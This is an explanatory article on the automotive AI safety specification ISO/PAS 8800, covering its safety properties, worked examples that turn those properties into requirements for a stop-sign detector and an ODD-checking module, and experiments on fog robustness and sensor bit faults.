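# Robustness, generalization, explainability and the other AI safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800

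## What ISO/PAS 8800 says about the properties of safe AI

ISO/PAS 8800, titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a specification published in December 2024 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It covers the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO's subcommittee for the electrical and electronic side of road vehicles (TC 22/SC 32) wrote the document, which is 172 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster, and with less consensus, than a full International Standard.

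The specification deals mainly with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that this disrupts the usual way of showing that software is safe. Engineers of conventional software write down what a function must do, then build and test against those requirements. A learned model is produced from training data without such written requirements, so confidence in it depends heavily on testing.

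ISO/PAS 8800 includes a set of safety-related properties, which are characteristics of an AI system, such as robustness, that affect whether its errors can cause harm. According to the document's official scope, their purpose is to support "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". This is the top-level claim of an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Showing that a system has one of these properties supports the argument but is never enough to complete it. For example, if a manufacturer shows that a camera system still finds pedestrians in drizzle, someone must also show that drizzle is the right condition to worry about and that the rate of missed pedestrians is low enough.

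The drafters seem to have had a firmer aim at first. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, wrote that the early draft "defines safety properties of the AI", and ISO's earlier project description also used "defines". The published scope uses "describes" instead. The change may be only editorial, but the softer verb suits a document that leaves most of the choices to the manufacturer.

### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and what lies outside

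Two older standards already covered vehicle safety, and ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends both. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a fault that fires an airbag on an empty road. Engineers rate each such hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings combine into an integrity level from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives unintended airbag deployment as an example of level D, the most demanding.

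ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which ISO 26262 leaves out. These are limits in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe a car with a hands-off steering function meant only for motorways. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway and wrongly locates itself on the motorway, although no sensor or chip has failed. It offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something.

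The same example shows why one standard cannot replace the other. ISO 26262 rates the hazard below level A, as QM (quality management), for which ordinary good practice is enough. But ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk, because the hazard could cause severe injuries and the driver might not regain control.

ISO/PAS 8800 follows this division, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and building on ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, which excludes an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance. ISO gives this controller as an example of a system that ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

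ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The people who apply the older standards to the whole vehicle still decide what could go wrong with it and how bad that would be. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a road-sign detector. An analysis under ISO 26262 first sets how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. The learned component then gets its own AI safety requirements, which are checkable demands that the AI system has to meet. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also treats finished safety analyses and system-level requirements as a precondition for starting.

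*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) questions that precondition. It argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. For Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver may stop watching the road, it argues that the older standards do not provide this breakdown. If that is right, the gap affects every property below, because deciding whether a component is "robust enough" requires a number from an analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 does not contain.

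### The properties one by one

The safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800 are a subset of the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for the whole field that ISO maintains with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European edition of that vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has a group of terms on trustworthiness and is meant for any kind of organisation. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the vocabulary's AI definitions except where they conflict with a safety-specific one. Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800, on pages 137 and 138, discusses the properties in detail. The annex is "informative", ISO's label for guidance that imposes no requirements.

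*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 groups the properties by scope. The group for the AI model, the trained part of the AI system that makes the inferences, includes robustness, generalization capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. This account is second-hand, and one of the paper's tables dates the specification to 2022, two years too early, so it is weak evidence of the exact wording, though decent evidence of which properties are in the group.

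Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when something disturbs the input. A robust sign detector still finds the stop sign when fog drifts across the road. Definitions differ on how much disturbance the system must withstand. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, defines robustness as keeping functional correctness "under any circumstances", according to the text reproduced on the software-quality site arc42. No camera can do that, because fog can always get thicker. Hawkins instead sets out graded ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign, and asks for acceptable performance within them. Only the second approach is usable for a vehicle, because a claim of robustness that names neither the disturbance nor its strength can't be tested.

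Robustness can refer to withstanding natural disturbances, such as fog, or deliberate attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues include attacks under the term, such as a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network perceive an empty road. Because an attacker looks for the network's weaknesses, good performance in fog is little evidence that the network can resist attacks, and resisting attacks is little evidence that it will perform well in fog.

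Generalization is acceptable performance on inputs from the intended domain that were not in the training data. Hawkins's detector learns from pictures of German roads but has to work on British ones, so every stop sign it encounters in service will be at a junction it has never seen. People often confuse generalization with robustness. Adding artificial haze to a training photograph that the model gets right tests robustness, while using a clear photograph of an unfamiliar junction within the operational design domain tests generalization. The operational design domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving function is meant to work. A foggy photograph of an unfamiliar junction tests both properties, and if the model fails on it, nobody can tell from that picture alone which one is missing.

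Abbaspour and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistent performance over time under normal conditions. For example, a module that judges whether the car is inside its operational design domain has to keep judging correctly by day and by night over many hours of driving. Reliability differs from robustness in that nothing is wrong with the input, but sources disagree about which conditions are normal. Abbaspour and colleagues put night driving under reliability, while Hawkins counts darkness among the disturbances that a robust detector has to withstand. Both choices are reasonable, because what is normal depends on how the engineers have defined the domain. But two manufacturers could run the same night-time test and file the result under different properties, which makes their safety arguments harder to compare even though they use the same terms.

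Predictability is the vaguest of the group. Pavlitska and colleagues list it without a gloss. In ordinary engineering use it means that people can form dependable expectations about what the system will put out. A detector that misses every stop sign with a low sun behind it is a bad detector, but a predictable one, and the designers can plan around it by handing control back to the driver at sunset. One that misses the odd sign for no visible reason leaves them nothing to plan with, even if it misses fewer signs overall. Hawkins gives a reason to care about this on the road: unpredictable behaviour from a vehicle can lead other drivers into sudden overtaking. (That concerns the behaviour of the whole vehicle, of which the model's output is only one cause.)

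ISO defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others", as reproduced in the Australian Government's *Terms and definitions*. Read literally, this definition is neutral, since a car should treat a child and a plastic bag differently by braking only for the child. Fairness adds a judgement about which differences are acceptable. Hardly anyone could defend a pedestrian detector that found adults more often than children. Abbaspour and colleagues treat bias and fairness together and apply them to places and road conditions instead of people, asking for similar accuracy in urban, suburban and rural areas and on dry and wet roads. This is sensible for safety, because a good average can hide poor accuracy in one region, but it leaves out what most people understand by fairness.

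Explainability is the degree to which people can be given understandable reasons for a model's output. If a car stopped suddenly on an open road, engineers with an explainable detector could trace the stop to a picture on an advertising board that the model had misclassified as a stop sign. Explainability is separate from predictability, which concerns what people can expect before the event, and a system may have either without the other. Pavlitska and colleagues caution that much of the AI literature reserves "explainability" for explanations constructed after the fact and uses "interpretability" for models whose workings are open to inspection from the start. They note that standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 use "explainability" without making that distinction.

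Transparency concerns the information people receive about an AI system. ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), classifies the information that different stakeholders may need. A transparent supplier would tell the carmaker which countries and weather conditions the training images came from. A supplier can provide or withhold this information whether or not anyone can explain the model's individual decisions.

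It is unclear how much weight ISO/PAS 8800 gives to transparency. Pavlitska and colleagues say it addresses explainability, but they do not include transparency in the group of properties they report. Neither word appears in the headings of the August 2024 draft, where the closest matches are two techniques in Annex G, saliency maps and interpretable latent features. A manufacturer that bases part of a safety argument on transparency would do well to state which meaning it intends, and not to assume that ISO/PAS 8800 defines the term.

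### Other lists, and whether this one is too broad

Other documents categorize these properties differently. The most similar is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), usually called TR 5469. It covers AI in safety functions across all industries, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts its general framework on safety properties to road vehicles. Under TR 5469, engineers are expected to select properties case by case for the application and its data, drawing on a catalogue of typical ones rather than a fixed list. The catalogue includes the level of automation, transparency and explainability (under a single heading), resistance to malicious inputs, and the maturity of the technology.

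For automotive camera perception, Pavlitska and colleagues report that TR 5469 has six properties. They compare these with a taxonomy by Sämann and colleagues, which lists five limitations of deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most camera perception. Three of the five have no counterpart in the model-related group of ISO/PAS 8800: lack of explainability, lack of efficiency and lack of plausibility. The document does address explainability, but outside that group. Lack of efficiency means that large networks need more computing power than a car can easily provide, and that shrinking them tends to reduce accuracy or robustness. Lack of plausibility means that a network can be highly confident about something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

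| Property | ISO/PAS 8800, model-related group | TR 5469, camera perception | Sämann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | yes | yes ("robustness-safeness") | yes |
| Generalization | yes | yes, with domain shift as a separate entry | yes |
| Explainability | no, though the document addresses it | no | yes |
| Reliability, predictability, bias, fairness | yes | no | no |
| Specificability, diversity, confidence | no | yes | no |
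| Efficiency, plausibility | no | no | yes |

Only robustness and generalization are in all three columns. A property missing from a column may still be covered in the document. Confidence, for instance, is missing from the ISO/PAS 8800 group, but the draft of Annex G has a section on calibrating it, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often the model is right. Still, three groups of experts, all considering neural networks in safety roles, agreed on only two of more than ten properties, so it would be a mistake to treat any of the lists as complete.

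Pavlitska and colleagues chose Sämann's list for their risk assessment. They considered the ISO/PAS 8800 list "too broad" for this purpose because it is not tailored to perception in automated vehicles. They found the TR 5469 properties too remote from the technical behaviour of neural networks.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that applications of AI vary so widely, and the state of the art moves so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product characteristics that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. Joyce and colleagues quoted this passage to a European Space Agency conference and counted the generality as an advantage. They argued that relatively little of the content is unique to cars, so aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers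 could use it as an interim measure until they have guidance of their own.

Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different users. ISO had to write for engine controllers as well as cameras, and a check for floating pedestrians is irrelevant to an engine controller. But a team building a camera detector would be unwise to rely only on the ISO/PAS 8800 list, because it omits three of the five weaknesses that Sämann and colleagues name. TR 5469 has the better rule here, which is to choose the properties for each case. The manufacturer then has to justify its choice, including any properties it leaves out.

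### Current status

The list of properties may change, because on 10 February 2026 ISO moved the specification to stage 90.92, the code for a document that is due for revision. The first edition remains published. ISO has abandoned both parts of a proposed two-part replacement. Part 2, "General requirements", which it abandoned on 16 March 2026, had the same scope as the 2024 edition, word for word, including the sentence about properties and unreasonable risk. As of May 2026 the project record listed no other successor, so it is unclear whether the revision will keep the specification's present form or expand Annex D beyond two pages.

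## How worked examples turn properties into safety requirements

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how engineers turn a property such as robustness into an AI safety requirement, but it leaves them to choose the numbers. Two published examples, a stop-sign detector and a module that checks where the car is, show how engineers arrive at such numbers and how a number's meaning can change in the process.

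### The derivation, step by step

The work starts with a definition of the AI system. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025) includes in this definition the safety requirements that the vehicle-level engineers have allocated to the AI system, its functions, the people it affects, its interfaces, and its input space, which is the range of situations and data it has to handle. Hawkins divides the input space into a semantic part, which describes the world outside the car, and a syntactic part, which describes the incoming data, such as the size and resolution of the camera images.

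Next, the engineers consider whether a shortfall in each safety-related property could cause harm. Mickle and Nelson reproduce Annex D's table, which lists twelve properties (transparency is not among them) and gives the scope of each. Properties that apply to the model, such as robustness, can become limits on measured performance. Explainability applies to the development process, so a requirement derived from it would specify what the engineers must do or record, and measuring the finished model's accuracy would not show whether they had met it.

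Further requirements come from safety analysis, which looks for the causes of dangerous errors, and from insufficiencies already found in testing or in cars on the road. Hawkins requires the team to trace every refined requirement to a source and to justify it. The source can be an allocated safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of some functional insufficiency. To justify the requirement, the team must show that meeting it would achieve the allocated requirement or would prevent or reduce the insufficiency. This takes an argument, whereas a database link is enough for tracing.

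Refinement often means replacing a number that nobody can calculate with checkable requirements. One of Mickle and Nelson's examples starts by limiting the probability that a network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row to one in a million per hour. The input space is too complex to compute that probability, so the engineers instead require that no double miss occurs in a stated number of driving hours and that the team demonstrates enough diversity among the pedestrians. Without the second requirement, the pedestrians could be mostly adults in daylight.

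The AI team must also report back to the vehicle-level engineers if the AI system falls short of a requirement or meets it in only part of the input space. Hawkins gives the example of renegotiating the detector's task so that it only has to work up to a certain level of fog. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, name unsuitable data, poor generalization to new conditions and too little evidence as likely reasons for such a change. Vehicle-level engineers can respond by narrowing the operating conditions or by adding a different kind of sensor.

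Worked examples can also move a requirement from the AI to another part of the system. Skoglund and colleagues study an AI model that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery, where a wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, uncontrolled heating. A simple monitor without AI watches voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate when it becomes dangerous. The AI model's requirements then cover only the failures that the monitor cannot handle. The same model could therefore have strict or lenient requirements, depending on what the designers put around it.

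### From missed signs to missed frames

Hawkins's case, which the British Standards Institution published in January 2025, starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins gives no figure. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs expected over 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. But the camera captures many frames of each sign, and the decision-making software can wait for several detections before acting, so the system architect works out how many frames with a detection the car needs. The distance from the sign at which it needs them depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

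This analysis leads to three safety requirements (SR1 to SR3), which Hawkins then converts into two machine learning requirements (MLR1 and MLR2):

| Requirement | What the detector must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres | The car has to stop in time |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, avoid detecting one, with a probability above 99% per frame | A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision |
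| SR3 | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | The car could obey a sign meant for another road |
| MLR1 | Score a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs | Combines SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| MLR2 | Reach the same score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage | Robustness |

Hawkins gives the factors behind the 95% but not the arithmetic, and the unit has changed from signs to frames. The change matters because two detectors with the same per-frame rate can miss different numbers of signs. As an invented example, suppose a car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, each in view for the same number of frames. One detector finds 190 of the signs in every frame and the other ten in none. A second finds all 200 signs but misses each of them in one frame out of twenty. Both reach 95% over all frames, but the first misses ten signs entirely.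 SR1 gives good protection if the errors are scattered, but a sign behind a branch is likely to be hard to detect in frame after frame. A separate limit on the share of signs missed entirely would cover such cases.

SR2 raises a similar problem. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 1% would allow one false stop sign detection every ten seconds on average. That rate is tolerable only if the software ignores isolated detections or, as Hawkins suggests, uses the car's GPS position to judge whether a stop sign is likely there.

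### What a score of 0.90 allows

Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 1 for object detectors that combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of position. Its two main ingredients are recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the confidence at which the detector reports a sign usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision *p* plotted against recall *r*:

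AP = ∫ *p*(*r*) d*r*, from *r* = 0 to *r* = 1

The mAP is the mean of this area over all object classes, so for stop signs alone it is just the area. It also depends on position, because a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Another invented detector makes no false detections up to a recall of 90%, and it never finds the remaining 10% of signs at any confidence setting. Its score is 1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90, so it passes MLR1. But it misses 10% of the signs in the images, twice the 5% that SR1 allows, so meeting MLR1 alone does not ensure that SR1 is met.

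Raising the threshold to 0.95 would exclude this detector, because precision cannot exceed 1 and so the score cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. But the score would still summarise performance across all confidence settings, while the car uses only one. It would be safer to keep the mAP for comparing models and to set separate limits on missed and false detections at the confidence setting the car will use.

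Hawkins anticipates the general problem, requiring a justification in the case that the chosen mAP threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, and warning that anyone using a composite score has to understand how its parts combine. The case does not include a worked version of that justification. For SR3, Hawkins wants engineers to show that a box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this seems to be the wrong way round, because safety requires that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres off also fails the mAP requirement.

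The difference matters in practice. Suppose the car judges distance from the apparent size of a sign, and the detector draws a box 5% too small in width and height around a sign 80 metres away. The overlap with the true box is still about 0.90, a close match, but the car places the sign about four metres too far away.

MLR2 turns robustness into a requirement by listing conditions and the levels of each. For example, rain and fog each have four levels from none to high, and obscuration can be none, 10% or 50%. A manufacturer copying this pattern should state whether the detector must score 0.90 in each condition separately, because a single score over all the images could hide a poor result in dense fog.

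### Requirements on the data

A learned model depends on its examples, so Hawkins also derives five data requirements (DR1 to DR5) from MLR1 and MLR2. The images must be representative of those from the car's camera (DR1) and show only signs used on British roads (DR2). Each labelled box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it (DR3). Every sign must have the same number of samples (DR4), and the data must include every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 (DR5).

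The team in the example has about 52,000 images of German roads, with 43 classes of sign, and checks them against each requirement. The images came from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution. Staff remove the signs that do not apply in Britain, which satisfies DR2 as written but does not add any British signs that the German roads lacked. For DR3, the team trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample of their work. To balance the classes, it merges several rare wildlife warnings into one and discards surplus speed-limit signs. Merging the warnings is sensible engineering, but it changes what the model can distinguish in order to meet a requirement on the data.

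DR5 is much more demanding than it looks. MLR2 has three conditions with four grades each and three with three grades each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images are spread over 43 classes, an average of about 1,200 per class. Even if every image in a class showed a different combination, the team would have to rule out about 30% of the combinations as not viable to cover the rest. Hawkins's team looks at how the features are distributed, finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, with random checks for relevance and accuracy. Some reliance on synthetic images seems unavoidable under a requirement like this, so their realism becomes part of the safety argument.

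### Counting errors in Qualcomm's example

Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for the module behind their hands-off steering example, which checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). They begin with a requirement from the ISO 21448 analysis that the system use diverse sensing for this check. Unlike Hawkins, they then give each property its own limit:

- **Robustness:** accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of up to 5 metres, blurred or noisy camera frames, or light to moderate rain or fog.
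- **Reliability:** at least 99% of classifications are correct by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation.
- **Fairness:** accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads.

This makes it easy to trace each number to its property. But the two halves of the reliability requirement only make sense together if "error" is defined. The safety analysis in the same example requires the module to compute its confidence that the car is inside the ODD at least five times a second. If it also classifies five times a second, it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the second limit allows one error. If every wrong output counts as an error, the 99% is redundant, because one error in 180,000 outputs already means 99.9994% accuracy.

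"One false classification" may mean one episode, however many outputs it lasts. Both limits then have an effect, but a system could meet them and still give 1,800 wrong outputs in a row over six minutes. A car at 100 km/h covers 10 kilometres in that time, possibly with the driver's hands off the wheel. The requirement therefore needs to limit the duration of each episode as well as the number of episodes.

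The remaining requirements show how the other inputs contribute. Abbaspour and colleagues derive one rule from the safety analysis: the system must alert the driver and start a controlled slowdown within 100 milliseconds if the confidence score drops below 0.80. They derive another from known insufficiencies, which requires the system to check calibration every ten minutes and to recalibrate or switch to other sensors if the GPS has drifted by more than 10 metres. A further rule, for failing sensors, requires the system to reduce the car's maximum speed and alert the driver if the fused confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds.

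The goal of Clause 9 is a complete and consistent set of requirements, and these nine do not quite meet it. If both confidence rules refer to the same score, the 0.80 rule always takes effect first, and it is unclear what the 0.75 rule adds. A GPS error of 7 metres is too large for the robustness requirement but too small to trigger recalibration. Another rule catches drift of more than 3 metres within 30 seconds, but not an error that builds up slowly. Abbaspour and colleagues call the example a proof of concept, and problems like these are easy to fix once found.

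The numbers in both cases are illustrations. ISO has not set 0.90 as the passing score for a detector or 99% as the reliability limit, so a supplier could not claim conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 by meeting either figure.

### Where the first number comes from

Both derivations start at the vehicle level, one with a permissible number of missed signs and the other with a requirement for diverse sensing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for taking this starting point as given. It describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, a traffic-jam function for motorways at up to 60 km/h. In driver assistance up to Level 2, the driver can correct most failures, so a team can set a lenient limit for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and check it in field tests. At Level 3, the driver is a much weaker safeguard. According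 to the paper, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into component performance but is vague about how to do so.

Its own breakdown multiplies four quantities:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × probability of hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

In one example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car meets this situation once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times an hour. If it fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. The team allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Dividing that by 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 gives a permissible failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million encounters. No single sensor is likely to achieve that, so the car has separate camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) channels and brakes when any two request it.

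The framework gives no limit for each channel here, but a rough one can be calculated. If each channel fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, two or more fail together with a probability of about 3*p*². Setting this equal to 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives a *p* of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in roughly 2,450 encounters. An AI team could start Clause 9 from a target like this. The estimate depends heavily on independence, but fog can impair the camera and the lidar at once. The BMW framework also states that its example values sacrifice some realism for clarity.

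*What's Really Different with AI?* similarly criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for demanding traceability from system-level safety to AI-specific safety without giving specific methods for it. The paper suggests starting from the car's desired behaviour. In its example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked cars. The analysis finds that nobody specified hidden areas as part of the environment, and it ends with a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The steps are easy to follow, but they yield no number because the example deliberately leaves out the risk assessment. The paper also points out that breaking down system-level measures into pass-fail criteria is difficult however engineers build the system, so the difficulty is not due to AI or ISO/PAS 8800 alone.

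A separate gap remains after the team has its requirements. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) argue in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what a manufacturer must achieve but not how to quantify, verify and validate it.

One reply to the criticism about vehicle-level risk is that ISO deliberately left that work to the vehicle-level standards, which include ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving as well as the two older ones. This is a fair defence of the drafters, but it helps a manufacturer only if those standards show how to break the risk down. ISO 21448 does at least part of this. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses Annex C.2 of that standard to convert an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous vehicle behaviour, and rates the method well for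 being mathematically defined. The BMW framework refers to the same annex for part of its calculation. The criticism still holds for the harder step, from the vehicle's behaviour to one learned component.

Abbaspour and colleagues offer a practical way round this. They set provisional requirements, measure the module across many test scenarios, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target, such as no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and measure again.

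This loop lets a team start without a complete breakdown, but the team still has to know how often an error leads to harm. At an average of 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the target, no more than one false classification in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. If leaving the ODD unsafely counts as such an event, as Abbaspour and colleagues suggest, the reliability requirement could be too lenient by a factor of up to 1,000. If only collisions count, the requirement may be strict enough, depending on how often drivers accept the wrongly offered function and how quickly they notice the mistake.

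## What experiments can measure about robustness and generalization

A robustness test starts with one disturbance, such as fog, and a set of inputs that the model normally handles well. The testers apply the disturbance weakly at first, then increase its strength step by step and record the level at which performance falls below the team's numerical requirement. That level is useful only if somebody can translate the scale of strength into conditions on the road.

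### The fog test on the stop-sign detector

Hawkins reports a test of this kind. The team adds artificial haze to its images, and the selected model keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe the method behind the test. They make haze by mixing each pixel with a fog colour:

hazy pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

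The haze level ε runs from 0, which leaves the picture clear, to 1, which leaves it blank.

This formula treats the whole picture alike, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Paterson and colleagues accept this and call ε a proxy for the density of the haze. More realistic synthetic fog uses the Koschmieder model, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note. In that model, the share of fog in a pixel depends on the distance *d* to the object and on how strongly the fog scatters light (β):

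ε = 1 − e^(−β*d*)

This allows a rough conversion between haze level and visibility. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. The requirement on missed signs (SR1) covers signs up to 80 metres away. At that distance, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When the visibility is only 100 metres, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of 0.91, and the level falls to 0.5 only when the car is within 23 metres of it. These figures are approximate, partly because stored pixel values are not proportional to light.

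Hawkins makes no such conversion. The fog levels in the robustness requirement (MLR2) have no visibility or haze level attached, so we can't tell whether 0.5 is enough for the highest one. The case also sets a more intuitive standard, that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but it doesn't give a figure for how well human drivers do. It reaches no conclusion about fog. A team repeating the test could photograph signs at known distances in fog of measured visibility, then check whether the detector fails where the haze test predicts. Such data is scarce, though, and one real fog test set that Taylor and colleagues mention has 101 images.

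It is also unclear what kind of model the haze result describes. Paterson and colleagues published DeepCert for image classifiers, which name the one object in a picture, and tested it on speed-limit signs in images of 32 × 32 pixels. For each picture, DeepCert finds the haze level at which the classifier fails by repeatedly halving the range of possible levels. A detector also has to locate the sign in a full scene, and its mAP is defined only for a set of images, so this search cannot be applied to it directly. Hawkins does not explain how the method was adapted.

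The result may come from a classifier. Hawkins calls the selected detector "Model 3b", and one of the classifiers in the DeepCert paper is model 3B. The case's data, about 52,000 German images in 43 classes, also matches a well-known benchmark for classifying signs, which *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists at 51,839 images. This evidence is not conclusive, but it would be unwise to cite the 0.5 as the measured performance of a real detector.

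The classifier experiments also produced a misleading score. One class of speed sign seemed almost unaffected by haze because the two most accurate models assigned a blank image to that class, so they were scored as correct on pictures in which no sign was visible. Testers can catch this by counting false detections as well as missed signs.

### Stuck bits in a battery estimator

A robust model also has to handle faults in the car's own sensors. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tested this on an AI model that estimates battery charge. The model is a recurrent neural network with LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, which are designed to process sequences. It takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature and estimates the remaining charge as a percentage. Other researchers had trained the model on data from a lithium-ion cell, and Skoglund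 and colleagues used the version they had trained for room temperature.

The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as 64 binary digits, or bits. To imitate a permanent hardware fault, the experimenters forced one bit to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of each input, 372 faults in all, and left out the first two bits because changing them could crash the program. They compared the model's estimates under each fault with its estimates from clean data, using the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large deviations.

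The effect of a stuck bit depends heavily on its position. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the later bits hold progressively finer digits. Forcing bit 12 to 1 turns a reading of 0.8 into 1.6, while forcing bit 64 makes no practical difference. Bits 3 to 10 were already 1 in every reading, so forcing them to 1 had no effect. Forcing one of them to 0 divides the reading by at least 16, which caused significant errors.

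Skoglund and colleagues' graphs show the largest errors for faults in the voltage, followed by current and then temperature. They report that, with bits stuck at 1, the voltage faults did most harm below about 44% charge, the current faults above about 73% and the temperature faults below about 33%. The voltage faults did most harm at low charge because forcing bit 11 to 1 changes the scaled voltage only when it is below 0.5, for example from 0.4 to 1.6. The scaled voltage falls that low only as the battery empties, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed this fault.

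Bits stuck at 0 distorted temperature readings more than any other input, but these faults in temperature changed the model's estimates least, presumably because the model gives temperature little weight. Engineers therefore have to run the model to rank faults, because they can't rank them by how badly they corrupt the data.

The experiment measures sensitivity. Skoglund and colleagues compare the estimates with the model's own clean output, not with the true charge, and they set no error limit that would make the experiment a pass-or-fail test. They consider estimates that are too low the most dangerous, because these are closely tied to gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment, but their error measures don't distinguish them from estimates that are too high. Their data covers only discharging, though they expect similar results for charging.

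Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the simpler monitor must catch such faults, and they leave testing it to future work. Testing could well reveal problems, because the monitor also relies on voltage and temperature. If the voltage sensor is faulty, the estimator and the monitor may both receive the same wrong reading. A second, independent voltage sensor would help.

### Statistical scores and formal proofs

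ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard for neural networks in any industry, describes several ways to score robustness (ISO, 2025). Voting on the draft closed in April 2026, and ISO still lists it as under development.

The simplest score in the draft is the performance drop, which is the difference between a metric's values on normal and disturbed data. If testers understand a disturbance well enough to model it, they can instead apply it to each input and count how often the model responds wrongly. In the fog example, this would be the share of signs that the detector loses at a given haze level. Methods from statistical reliability engineering estimate the probability of a failure when the disturbance varies at random, and some steer the sampling towards rare failures. The draft requires testers to set a threshold before each assessment but gives no numbers, so a manufacturer has to get them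 from its safety analysis.

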